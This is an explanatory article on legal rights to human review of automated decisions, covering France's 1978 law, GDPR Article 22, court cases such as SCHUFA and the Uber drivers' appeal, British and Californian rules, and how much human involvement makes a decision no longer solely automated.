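# The right to human review of automated decisions, and whether people should have a general right to refuse AI

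## What a right to human review is and where it came from

A right to human review entitles someone to have a decision that software made about them re-examined by a person with the power to change it. It is part of the law on automated decision-making, which means using software to make decisions about people, with or without human involvement. Laws of this kind date from the 1970s. The best known today is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

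People who ask for "a human" want different things. Suppose a woman applies online for a loan. The lender's software scores her below a threshold, and a minute later she gets a refusal that no employee has looked at. Now suppose a man wants to know where his parcel is, and the retailer's help page offers him only a chatbot. The chatbot correctly tells him that the parcel will come on Thursday, but he would still rather have talked to someone.

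The borrower has lost something and wants a person to review the decision. The customer objects to dealing with a machine at all, even a perfectly accurate one, and has no decision to complain about.

### Four claims

*The right to human decision*, a single-author paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning that covers the law, ethics and practical difficulties of the subject, discusses three of the things the borrower might ask for. The first is review, in which she contests the software's refusal and a human reviewer has the last word. The second is an opt-out, which lets her choose, before the decision is made, to have a human decide instead of a machine. The third is a law that excludes machines from lending decisions entirely, whatever individual applicants prefer.

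Review, opt-outs and exclusion place different burdens on different people. Review takes up the lender's staff time only when someone complains. An opt-out requires the lender to keep enough loan officers available for everyone who might choose one. Exclusion prevents both sides from choosing the software, even when the applicant would have been happy with its quick answer.

None of the three helps the man with the parcel, because each concerns who makes a decision and nobody has made one. He needs a general right to refuse AI, which is a right to decline any dealing with an AI system, whether or not it decides anything, without being worse off for it. *Data Justice in Practice* (2022), a guide for software developers, lists a right to demand that a person review decisions that an AI system has made or informed. It separately lists a right to choose contact with a human being rather than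 a robot. This second right is close to a general right to refuse, but weaker, because it yields to "competing legitimate grounds".

Legal writing often puts several of these claims under one name. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, treated the right as a new one that European law had embraced and American law was moving towards, and observed that no jurisdiction had defined it precisely. It is hard to define partly because, as *The right to human decision* points out, the line between a human decision and an AI decision is not always clear, and will blur more as people and software decide together.

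### France, 1978

The oldest of these laws is French and came out of a controversy over government computing projects. In early 1974, the press and public reacted sharply to projects such as SAFARI, which would have used a single identifier for each person across all public registers and files. The prime minister forbade departments to link any more files without his permission, and the government set up a commission to propose safeguards.

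The report of the Commission Informatique et libertés (1975) found little actual harm to people's liberties from computers. Private agencies, for example, were offering to tell employers which workers to distrust, but they had not yet computerised their files. The commissioners were worried about future systems that would gather data from many sources about job-seekers, foreign workers, patients and people asking for credit. They wanted to start on protective measures early because most take effect slowly. Part of the report deals with people's ability to dispute the "truths" that come out of computers.

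Parliament put that idea into the law of 6 January 1978. It had adopted the final text, which appears in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), the previous December. Under Article 2, a court decision that involved judging someone's behaviour could not rest, even partly, on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. An administrative or private decision of the same sort could not rest on such processing alone, so a bank or a ministry could use a machine-made profile as long as something else also went into the decision. Article 3 gave everyone a right to know and to contest the information and the reasoning in any automated processing whose results are used against them.

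The 1978 law therefore already had a rule excluding machines, which applied to courts, and the beginnings of a right to review, although Article 3 did not mention a human reviewer. The rule for courts has lasted, and *Place des algorithmes dans le secteur juridique* (2022) cites it, slightly reworded and renumbered as Article 47, as the main guarantee against a wholly algorithmic justice system.

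### The 1995 directive

According to *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000), fewer than a handful of countries had a provision like France's before the EU adopted its Data Protection Directive in 1995. Article 15 of the directive required every member state to give people a right not to be subject to certain decisions. The right covered decisions that had legal or other significant effects on the person and were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work, creditworthiness or conduct.

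Bygrave traces the article to two main worries at the European Commission, which drafted it. In 1990 the Commission was concerned that powerful institutions, which held extensive profiles of individuals, would make decisions based on a person's "data shadow" alone, leaving the person no influence over the outcome. Later it also worried that officials and employees might give too much weight to a computer's output, because of its "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and stop taking responsibility for decisions. Researchers now call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

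A remedy for one of these worries may not address the other. A loan officer who hears the borrower out goes a long way towards fixing the complaint that nobody listens to her, but may change very little if loan officers defer to the software. Article 15 was better suited to the complaint about participation, because it applied only to decisions made *solely* by machine. It did not cover decisions in which an employee gave the score some thought but too much weight.

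The drafters had borrowers in mind. They accepted that a lender could approve a loan on a score alone, because an applicant who gets what she asked for needs no protection. For applicants with bad scores, one safeguard they suggested was a form of human review, in which a person would study the case before the lender gave its final answer.

The directive did not itself ban automated decisions. Bygrave explains that a member state could comply by letting people object, in which case automated decisions would still be made about anyone who did not. If someone did object, on Bygrave's reading, the controller (the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used) had to look critically at the criteria behind the decision, but did not have to change them or add others. In practice, then, a right worded as a way to avoid automated decisions was a right to have someone check them.

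Few people used Article 15, but calling it a dead letter, as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) does, seems a little too strong. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna (2022) collected cases involving it in *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation. In 1998 France's highest court for civil and criminal cases considered the article in a prosecution that used computer statistics to compare physiotherapists' treatments and fees with those of their colleagues. The court held that the article did not apply, because the statistics did not define anyone's profile or personality. In January 2018 the Italian data protection authority applied the Italian version to a car-sharing company whose software set personal rates from customers' habits and characteristics, and the company paid a fine of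 €60,000. The French authority also used the rule against the country's university admissions system. Still, these are few cases for more than twenty years, and Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna describe the old rule as scarcely enforced.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 22 keeps the core of the 1995 right. The drafters rewrote it partly because member states had put Article 15 of the directive into national law in very different ways, and they wanted one rule for the whole Union. The new text names profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict something about a person, such as whether they will repay a loan. The directive applied only if the software was evaluating the person in some respect, but Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna note that a decision can qualify under Article 22 without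 any profiling.

The article has four paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 sets out the rule that a person has the right not to be subject to a significant decision that is solely automated. A decision is solely automated if no human has a meaningful part in the outcome, and significant if it changes the person's legal position or affects them about as seriously. The GDPR's preamble, quoted in Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), gives the examples of online recruitment without any human intervention and the automatic refusal of an online credit application, which closely matches the borrower's case.

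Under the three exceptions in paragraph 2, an organisation may leave a significant decision to a machine if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The consent exception was new in the GDPR. The European Parliament had asked for one while the directive was still in draft, but the Commission refused, arguing that consent protects nobody when the two sides are on unequal terms, as a job-seeker and an employer are.

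Paragraph 3 attaches conditions to those exceptions and explicitly introduces human review into EU law. When an organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least allow the person to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The 1995 directive had left member states to define most of the safeguards.

Paragraph 4 sets stricter rules for sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. A decision that falls under one of the exceptions may rely on such data only if the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both cases require suitable safeguards.

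The right is narrower than its reputation suggests. Article 22 requires a controller to offer human review only if it leaves the decision to a machine. A lender whose loan officers take a meaningful part in every refusal owes nobody a review under this article, however bad the refusals are. Paragraph 3 does not cover decisions authorised by national law, so someone refused a benefit under such a law can get human review only if that law's safeguards include it. The controller also provides the reviewer, so a borrower's appeal goes back to the lender that turned her down.

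The regulation also does not describe what contesting a decision involves. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) repeats the view of the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban that the right to contest is "barely articulated" there. The same paper distinguishes contesting a decision under paragraph 3 from objecting to automation itself, which paragraph 1 can be read to allow. Getting an explanation is different from both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points to the GDPR's preamble, which mentions a right to an explanation of the decision, and to Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which lets people obtain one for significant decisions that draw on certain high-risk AI systems. An explanation may help the borrower argue her case, but it does not give her a person to hear it.

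The man with the parcel gets nothing from any of the four paragraphs, because the chatbot decided nothing about him.

### How far the right has spread

Versions of the right now exist well beyond Europe. Shany's *From digital rights to international human rights* surveys them as of December 2023. Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's updated data protection treaty of 2018, gives each person a right not to be subject to a significant, solely automated decision "without having his or her views taken into consideration". By then it had 31 ratifications, three of them from outside Europe, and needed 38 to come into force. The African Union's 2014 convention on cyber security and personal data also provides for the right, and had come into force in June 2023 with 15 states. China's personal information law of 2021 lets people demand an explanation of a solely automated decision that significantly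 affects them, and reject the decision. Several American states had put a similar right into their consumer laws, and the White House had included an opt-out in its non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

Shany took all this as a sign that the right was becoming a human right in international law, supported by arguments from dignity and fair process. But the same survey found that the right's content varied a good deal. Some texts ban certain decisions, others let people opt out, and others offer an appeal afterwards. Convention 108+ requires only that somebody take the person's views into account. Broad agreement is easier to find in guidelines than in binding law. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed the right in some form. Together, the endorsers govern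 most of the world's population.

Some American legislation requires human involvement in a decision even if nobody requests it. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (2026) describes a wave of state bills that do this for particular kinds of decisions, including a new Washington law that requires a physician to review certain algorithmic decisions.

The most recent changes have gone in different directions. According to Rijo, California's rules on automated decision-making technology begin to apply to businesses on 1 January 2027. Britain, which had kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, replaced it on 5 February 2026 with provisions that generally allow significant automated decisions if safeguards are in place, but keep the tighter restriction for sensitive data.

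## When a decision counts as made solely by a machine

Article 22 and its British replacement apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Few organisations leave people out altogether. A bank's loan officers may see only some applications, or see every one for a few seconds. What those officers do can determine whether an unsuccessful applicant has any right to a review.

The legal tests are easier to compare with a hypothetical example. A lender receives 1,000 loan applications in a month. Its software scores every applicant, refuses 300 outright and approves 500. It sends the other 200, who have middling scores, to a clerk with a recommendation to refuse 120 and approve 80. The clerk spends 20 seconds on each, about 67 minutes in total, and follows the recommendation in 198 cases. In the other two, the clerk approves loans that the software had recommended refusing.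 The lender has refused 418 people, 300 by software alone and 118 with the clerk's agreement.

The 300 are the easy part. The tests differ mainly over the 118.

### The European regulators' guidance

The GDPR does not define "solely". The standard reading comes from the Article 29 Working Party, a group of the EU's national data protection authorities, which last revised its guidance on automated decisions in February 2018. *Should we ban automated decisions?* (Adams-Prassl, 2025) reprints the main passage. The regulators warned that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the software's profiles to people without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. Human oversight counts only if it is more than a token gesture. The person doing it must have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and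 should consider all the relevant data.

The clerk clearly has authority, because they have overruled the software twice. Competence depends on training, which the lender would have to document. The lender would find it harder to show that the clerk considered the data, because twenty seconds is enough to read a score and a recommendation, but hardly enough to read someone's income, debts and payment history and form a view of them.

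The 200 cases were near the borderline, where two independent assessors ought to disagree fairly often, so 99% agreement suggests that the clerk was not assessing them. The lender could reply that the clerk agreed so often because the software was right, but that reply would be stronger if the cases had been obvious. A regulator following the guidance would probably treat the 118 refusals as solely automated, but would have to look at the lender's files to be sure.

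### The Uber and Ola drivers

Dutch courts have had to decide whether a company's human checks were good enough. Drivers for Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, went to court in Amsterdam to find out how software had made decisions about them. Uber's software had flagged some of the drivers for suspected fraud, and the company had closed their accounts. Uber argued that employees on a specialist risk team had investigated the signals before the company closed any driver's account. In 2021 the district court accepted this as human involvement.

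On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that Uber had not shown that its employees' role was much more than symbolic. The staff had worked at a distance from the drivers, and Uber had not given the drivers a hearing before deactivating their accounts.

Ola's case was simpler in one respect, because the district court had already found that no employee took part when Ola's software deducted money from drivers for rides it classed as invalid. On appeal, the drivers also won access to information about the fraud scores and earnings profiles that the software had assigned them.

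Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, draws a working rule from these and other rulings across the EU. Human review does not count if it is rubber-stamping, meaning that the reviewers have no criteria for interpreting the software's output or no authority to depart from it. The hypothetical clerk has the authority, but if the lender has given the clerk only the score, the clerk lacks the criteria and is in much the same position as Uber's risk team.

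The Uber ruling also bears on the burden of proof. The drivers could not have known how the risk team worked, and they won because Uber failed to show that it had done enough. Uber has continued to have difficulties with Article 22, and Rijo reports that it was fined €825 million over automated decisions.

### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

All of this assumes that the decision is the refusal of the loan or the closing of the account. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered whether an earlier step in the process could itself be the decision.

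SCHUFA is a private German company that scores people's creditworthiness for its business customers. It groups each person with others who have similar characteristics, and predicts that the person will behave as the others have. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to delete some that she said was wrong. The company gave her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information, and that its customers made the decisions.

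Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether the score was itself an automated decision. In December 2023 the CJEU held that it was, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

The CJEU considered the parts of Article 22's test one at a time. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. In a single paragraph, it treated the "solely" condition as met, noting that everyone agreed the scoring was profiling. It considered the lender's conduct only when assessing whether the decision had significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the CJEU said the score played a "determining role".

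The court treated SCHUFA's score as a decision in itself mainly because OQ could otherwise have been left without an explanation from either company. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind it, because SCHUFA would have decided nothing. The bank might have to explain it, but generally could not, because it did not have the information.

Suppose the invented lender buys its scores from an agency like SCHUFA. The scores led directly to 300 refusals, and the clerk departed from the recommendation in only 2 of 200 cases. On those figures, the lender draws strongly on the scores, so all 418 unsuccessful applicants can say that the agency made an automated decision about them, without anyone having to measure how long the clerk spent on each case.

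The test is weak here because a rate of agreement does not show whether a clerk copied the score or studied each file and reached the same conclusion. The CJEU did not have to separate the two. The agency, as the controller for the scoring, also then owes the applicants human intervention. If the clerk's part counts as meaningful, the lender itself may still owe the 118 nothing.

The position is less clear if the lender calculates its own scores, because it would then hold all the information, leaving no gap in protection between two companies. The court's broad reading of "decision" might still apply. Mike takes the ruling to mean that an intermediate output can be an automated decision whenever it materially shapes what follows, but Adams-Prassl thinks the judgment has, if anything, added to the confusion.

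### "Solely and decisively"

The CJEU had used a different formula in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about French surveillance law. It said that authorities cannot base a measure that harms someone "solely and decisively" on the result of software that analyses traffic and location data from people's communications. Such analysis always has some margin of error, the court reasoned, so a person must first re-examine any positive result individually, "by non-automated means" (quoted in Adams-Prassl).

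This was not a ruling on Article 22 and does not bind lenders, but it is a useful comparison because the re-examination has to come before the harm and the person affected does not have to ask for it. The word "decisively" also draws attention to how much weight the machine's result carried. Unfortunately, the formula joins "solely" and "decisively" with "and", so read literally it would permit a measure that rested decisively on a machine's result as long as it did not rest *solely* on it.

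If the formula applied to the lender, the 300 refusals would fail because nobody re-examined them. The 118 would be harder to judge. The clerk looked at each application individually before the lender refused it, but reading a score off a screen and agreeing with it is not obviously re-examination by non-automated means. To satisfy the requirement, the clerk would need to go back to the applicant's finances, and the 20 seconds again count against the lender.

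### Britain's "no meaningful human involvement"

Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, headed *Automated decision-making*, put meaningful involvement into British statute by adding Article 22A to the UK GDPR. Under that article, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether the involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision "is reached by means of profiling", according to the unofficial copy of the law in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*.

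The detail comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator. Under the draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the human should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome, with discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
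- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

A human should review the organisation's decision about each person. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unreviewed. Human involvement in designing the system or entering the data is not enough either.

The ICO considers human involvement meaningful when a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late and an HR manager reviews the attendance data before issuing a warning. It considers a decision solely automated when a bank's software sets a customer's credit limit from their profile and an employee looks at the case only if the customer later challenges it.

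The hypothetical clerk looks at all 200 files in time. But it is doubtful that the clerk understands the system and takes the underlying data into account, for the same reasons as under the European guidance, and the heavy reliance on profiling adds to the doubt. The 118 refusals are therefore probably solely automated in Britain too.

Some of the 300 might not count as decisions made solely by a machine. Under the draft guidance, software that only applies a simple rule set by a human does not make a decision. The ICO's example is a shop that decides in advance which payment cards it accepts. If the lender's managers had decided never to lend to anyone under 18, a refusal on that ground would be their decision. A refusal based on a score is different, because the software is evaluating the person.

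None of this is final. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May, and *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still described the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". Ministers can also change the test without a new Act. Article 22D of the UK GDPR lets the Secretary of State make regulations declaring that cases of a given kind do, or do not, have meaningful human involvement. Such regulations could determine whether decisions like the clerk's count as made solely by a machine.

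### California's "replace or substantially replace"

California defines the technology instead of the decision. According to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA approves regulations on automated decisionmaking technology, risk assessments, cybersecurity audits*, the state's rule covers any technology that handles personal information if its computations "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking".

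A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. As Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* explains, decisions with "human involvement" fall outside the definition, but the involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision. This is close to the European regulators' test, though the wording is very different.

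The software replaces human decision-making for the 300. For the 118, the lender would need to show that the clerk analysed something besides the score, which is hard to do in 20 seconds.

An earlier, much wider draft rule from the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) also covered technology used to "substantially facilitate" human decision-making, which meant using its output as a key factor in a human's decision. That draft would have covered all 418 refusals, however carefully the clerk worked. The agency narrowed the definition after Governor Gavin Newsom urged caution to avoid stifling the industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*.

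The CPPA also removed references to artificial intelligence. One commenter feared that companies would now call their algorithms "AI" and claim to be exempt. The agency disagreed in its published replies, because the definition covers any technology that replaces human decision-making, whatever a company calls it.

### Quasi-automation

If a court accepts the clerk's 20 seconds as meaningful, the 300 people whom the software refused can ask for a human to intervene, at least where the lender relies on contract or consent. The 118 whom the clerk refused have no such right, because a person spent 20 seconds on their applications. Many of them would have been better off without the clerk's involvement.

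This gives the lender a reason to use the least expensive human involvement the law will accept. In this example, one clerk could take 118 refusals outside the right by spending a little over an hour on them across a month. With another 100 minutes of clerk time, the lender could put the 300 through the same process and have no obligations to anyone under the right.

In 2019, Ben Wagner, a researcher on technology and human rights, used the term "quasi-automation" for systems that are effectively automatic because humans only rubber-stamp the output. The word "meaningful" in the newer tests is meant to exclude such systems. It works against the crudest arrangements, such as review by an employee who cannot change the result, but less well when a clerk has full authority and some training but no time. The lender can then cite the two loans that the clerk rescued as evidence of meaningful review.

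An applicant who receives a letter with an employee's name on it cannot tell whether that employee spent an hour on the case or 20 seconds, so she may never find out that she had a right to human review.

### Decisions in several stages

Even an excellent clerk would not solve every problem, because the software has already selected which 200 people get any human review before the clerk sees a file.

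*Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) examines such arrangements, and *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR* (Davis and Schwemer, 2023) builds on its account. Binns and Veale contrast a single automated step with "multi-stage profiling systems", in which human involvement may vary by stage or by outcome. The invented lender varies it by stage, using software to sort everyone and a clerk to finish some cases. Another lender might vary it by outcome, letting software approve loans on its own but sending every possible refusal to a person. Both lenders involve humans, but the second gives far more protection to applicants facing refusal.

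On the usual reading, Article 22 does not apply if a human makes the final decision. Davis and Schwemer object that this assumes only the final decision matters, when nothing in the text rules out an earlier, wholly automated decision on the way to a human one. They wanted "decision" to include recommendations and other measures that lead to a particular result for someone, and the CJEU moved in that direction six months later in SCHUFA. They also raised the counterargument that the drafters must have included "solely" for a reason. If every recommendation is itself a decision, a human who acts on one can never take the case outside the article, so "solely" would have no effect.

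An automated tool can affect a case before an official decides it. From 2015 to 2020 the British Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officers gave more scrutiny to those with higher ratings. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the law firm Foxglove challenged the tool, as Palmiotto (2024) recounts in *When Is a Decision Automated?*. The Home Office replied that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". In August 2020, before a court could hear the case, it promised to stop using the tool.

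The Home Office's description may have been accurate, since an officer did make each final decision. The problem is that an applicant from a disfavoured country faced a more suspicious officer because of a rating that no human had given her. The SCHUFA ruling may not help her, because it concerned a low credit score that led to refusal in almost all cases, whereas a high risk rating led to closer scrutiny, which an applicant might pass.

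The ICO's *What is the impact of Article 22 of the UK GDPR*, written before the 2025 Act, had a more promising approach to decisions made in stages. Under it, organisations had to identify the step that "produces or overwhelmingly determines" the effect on the person, and then ask whether a human controlled that step. For the 118, that step is arguably the score. For a visa applicant, it might have been the officer's interview or the risk rating, depending on how often the rating determined the outcome.

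Mike would go further and assess the stages together, so that a series of automated steps could come under Article 22 if their combined effect on someone's livelihood, credit or benefits is serious, even if no single step would be enough. This suits platform work, where a driver may lose income through many small rankings and flags. It would also make compliance harder, because a company would have to assess the joint effect of systems it may have bought and run separately.

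### What still protects people outside the right

Other laws still apply to decisions that fall outside Article 22. Davis and Schwemer point out that the GDPR's other duties, such as having a lawful basis for using the data, apply to automated tools whether or not a human takes part. Adams-Prassl adds that discrimination law can apply to a biased system regardless of how many clerks work alongside it. The AI Act's right to an explanation can apply as well. These duties can help the 118 find out what happened or challenge particular faults, but none of them entitles an applicant to have another person look at her case.

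Samiul Huq argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026) that British public law offers something closer to a check on the reviewer. (A different Huq wrote *A Right to a Human Decision*.) The UK GDPR's safeguards for automated decisions stop applying once a human is meaningfully involved, even if AI has materially influenced the outcome. Samiul Huq relies instead on the duty to inquire, which the House of Lords set out in the *Tameside* case in the 1970s.

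Tameside council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils for them before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education minister thought the council could not select the pupils in time, and ordered it to go ahead with the comprehensives.

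Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to proceed. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not informed himself adequately because he had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

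Applying the duty to AI would require officials to inquire into the software as well as the applicant. Suppose the invented lender is a council that makes hardship loans, and its clerk follows a score in 198 cases out of 200. An official who relies on the score that heavily would need to know the applicant's income and also have some basis for thinking that the system is suitable for hardship loans and reasonably reliable. On Samiul Huq's argument, how much the official must find out depends on the statute behind the decision and on how far the official relies on the system.

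Unlike the data protection tests, this duty has the advantage of applying even when a human is involved, so the council cannot escape it by involving a member of staff. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making*, a law firm's note for councils, uses *Tameside* similarly, warning that an authority may be in difficulty if it cannot explain where its key inputs came from or how good they are.

The duty is fairly weak, however. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), the litigation over where to rebury Richard III, the court explained that what to look into is mainly the authority's decision. Judges step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries had produced the necessary information, not merely because more inquiries would have been sensible. Paul Craig, a leading scholar of administrative law, doubts that this standard is sufficient for AI and has suggested more searching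 review where fundamental rights are at risk. Samiul Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more central information about the system's reliability becomes to a rational decision.

Craig's worry seems more realistic for an applicant. She has to bring a court case, and her lawyers have to show that the missing information was so important that deciding without it was irrational. If she wins, the council usually has to decide again. The duty binds only public authorities, so it doesn't protect a private lender's customers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) reached a similar view of British law as a whole, calling it "patchy and confused" and warning that some people harmed by AI will get no redress.

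### Whether the line still works

Human and automated decisions were easier to tell apart when a computer produced a number and a person either used it or did not. Palmiotto, who studied migration and asylum systems in Europe, argues that most real cases fall outside the legal categories, because software usually takes over parts of a decision and leaves the rest to officials. Partly automated decisions can still do severe damage. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, software assigned risk ratings but did not make the final decisions, yet thousands of families went into debt and the authorities took more than a thousand children into care.

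Newer tools make it even harder to tell who decided. Davis and Schwemer imagine one that finds similar past cases for an official considering a welfare claim. The tool gives no score, so the official has no recommendation to follow or overrule, and nobody could calculate a rate of agreement like the clerk's 198 in 200. But the tool may still determine the result, because it selects the precedents the official reads. An official could satisfy every item in the ICO's list and still judge the claim only against the cases the tool selected.

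Adams-Prassl reviewed how national courts and regulators have applied Article 22 and found that they interpret "solely" in seriously inconsistent ways. He concluded that a single rule for consumer credit, healthcare, public services and employment was never likely to work. He proposed replacing it with rules for particular fields. Some of these rules would ban the automation of specific decisions. Others would involve people in designing a system, let them challenge individual results afterwards, or require regular checks on the system as a whole.

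That is a strong case against relying on the line everywhere, but it doesn't make the line useless. Everyone can classify the 300 score-based refusals. Quite ordinary facts would also settle the 118: how long the clerk had, what was on the screen, what training the clerk had received and how often the outcome changed. Applicants don't know these facts but the lender does, so the test works much better if the organisation has to prove that its humans took a real part, which Uber could not do. The European guidance and the ICO's draft both tell organisations to record the human's role, though a record showing only that the clerk opened the file would prove very little.

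Replacing "solely" with a test of influence, as California's first draft did, would protect more people. It would still leave a question of degree, because someone would have to decide when a score was a key factor and when it was merely useful. It would also cover decisions by conscientious loan officers who consult a score and then think for themselves.

Even rules for a single field do not fully avoid the problem. Article 10(5) of the EU's Platform Work Directive, which Adams-Prassl considers a good model, requires that any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account "shall be taken by a human being". Uber would presumably have said that its risk team met this requirement.

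## Which decisions are covered, and whether the law bans them or lets people object

Whichever test a court uses, it would find that software alone refused 300 of the hypothetical lender's applicants. Article 22 covers those refusals only if they affect the applicants seriously enough. Even then, one of three exceptions may let the lender leave the decisions to its software.

### How serious the effect must be

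Some decisions are significant because they have "legal effects", which are fairly easy to identify. In their 2018 guidance, the European regulators gave the examples of cancelling someone's contract, denying them housing benefit and refusing to let them into a country.

Nobody has a legal right to a loan, so the borrower has to show that the refusal affects her about as seriously as a legal effect would. The regulators ask whether a decision can significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether its effects last, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination. They count decisions about credit, jobs, health care and university places as serious enough, but not most targeted advertising, such as a fashion shop's adverts aimed at women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels region.

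Whether a decision crosses the threshold can depend on who is affected. The regulators thought that advertising might cross it if a company repeatedly showed high-interest loans to people in financial difficulty, who might borrow and end up deeper in debt. Personalised prices might cross it if they were high enough to shut someone out of a service. This approach is sensible from the individual's point of view but difficult for companies, which have to classify a system before they know whom it will hurt.

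Judges have disagreed about which decisions affect people significantly. The drivers who sued Uber in Amsterdam also asked about the software that matched them with passengers. The district court ruled in 2021 that matching did not significantly affect them, but the Court of Appeal ruled in 2023 that it did, because drivers' earnings depend on the rides they are offered. In 2024 the district court found that X, the social network, had significantly affected a user by automatically making his account harder to find. He used the account for his work, and someone who used X only for leisure might well have lost.

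California's rules list the fields they cover: lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and health care, but not advertising. A company can check a list more easily than it can predict how badly a decision will affect each person. However, a list like California's would not have helped the user of X.

Favorable decisions can meet the European threshold too. An approved loan creates a contract, which is a legal effect, so on the wording of Article 22 the lender also needs an exception for its 500 automatic approvals.

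### What the three exceptions let through

Private companies usually look first to the contract exception. Most of the argument over it is about the word "necessary", which the regulators read narrowly. In their view, automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well. But they accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to discard the irrelevant ones.

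The invented lender has a weaker case because it receives only 1,000 applications a month. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take 333 hours, the work of two or three full-time loan officers. That would be expensive but possible. The lender cannot use the exception if "necessary" means that people could not do the job, but nearly every online lender can use it if the word means that automation is a reasonable way to offer quick, cheap loans.

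The exception for decisions authorised by law depends on what each legislature permits, and a single statute can exempt millions of decisions. Germany allows its tax offices to issue assessments entirely by machine. Its other agencies can automate a decision if a specific law permits it and the decision involves no discretion. France also permits automated administrative decisions, but its Constitutional Council ruled in 2018 that an authority cannot rely solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control.

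Consent counts only if people can refuse without suffering for it. A lender that relies on consent therefore needs another way to assess applicants who refuse, which in practice means keeping loan officers. Employers and public authorities can seldom use this exception because they deal with people on unequal terms, a problem that worried the Commission when it drafted the directive.

Together, the exceptions cover much ordinary automation. Article 22 is most restrictive for organisations, such as credit agencies, that have no contract with the person, no statute authorising the decision and no realistic way of getting consent. In the SCHUFA case, the Wiesbaden court thought that only one provision of German law could authorise the company's scoring, and it seriously doubted that the provision was compatible with EU law.

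### A ban or a right to object

Lawyers argued for years about whether a "right not to be subject" to a decision means that an organisation must not make such a decision unless an exception applies, or that it may do so until the person objects.

The legal scholar Luca Tosoni defended the second reading in 2021, and there is a good case for it. Article 22 is in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, and people exercise most of those rights by making a request. On the same day as the GDPR, the EU adopted a directive on police data that requires member states to prohibit decisions of this kind, so its legislators could have written an explicit ban into Article 22 too. As Bygrave explained, member states could satisfy the 1995 directive by letting people object. A ban also restricts automated decisions that people are happy with, such as the 500 approvals.

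The best argument for reading Article 22 of the GDPR as a ban is that it makes an exception for explicit consent. If a lender could automate its decisions until someone objected, it would not need anybody's explicit consent, and the exception would have no purpose. The preamble also supports this reading, since it says automated decisions "should be allowed" in the excepted cases, which would be odd if they were allowed anyway. Article 21 also expressly creates a "right to object", a phrase the legislators could have used in Article 22 but did not.

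The consent argument seems stronger, and the EU's Court of Justice settled the question in SCHUFA. It held that Article 22 lays down "a prohibition in principle", which an organisation can infringe even if the affected person has not invoked it.

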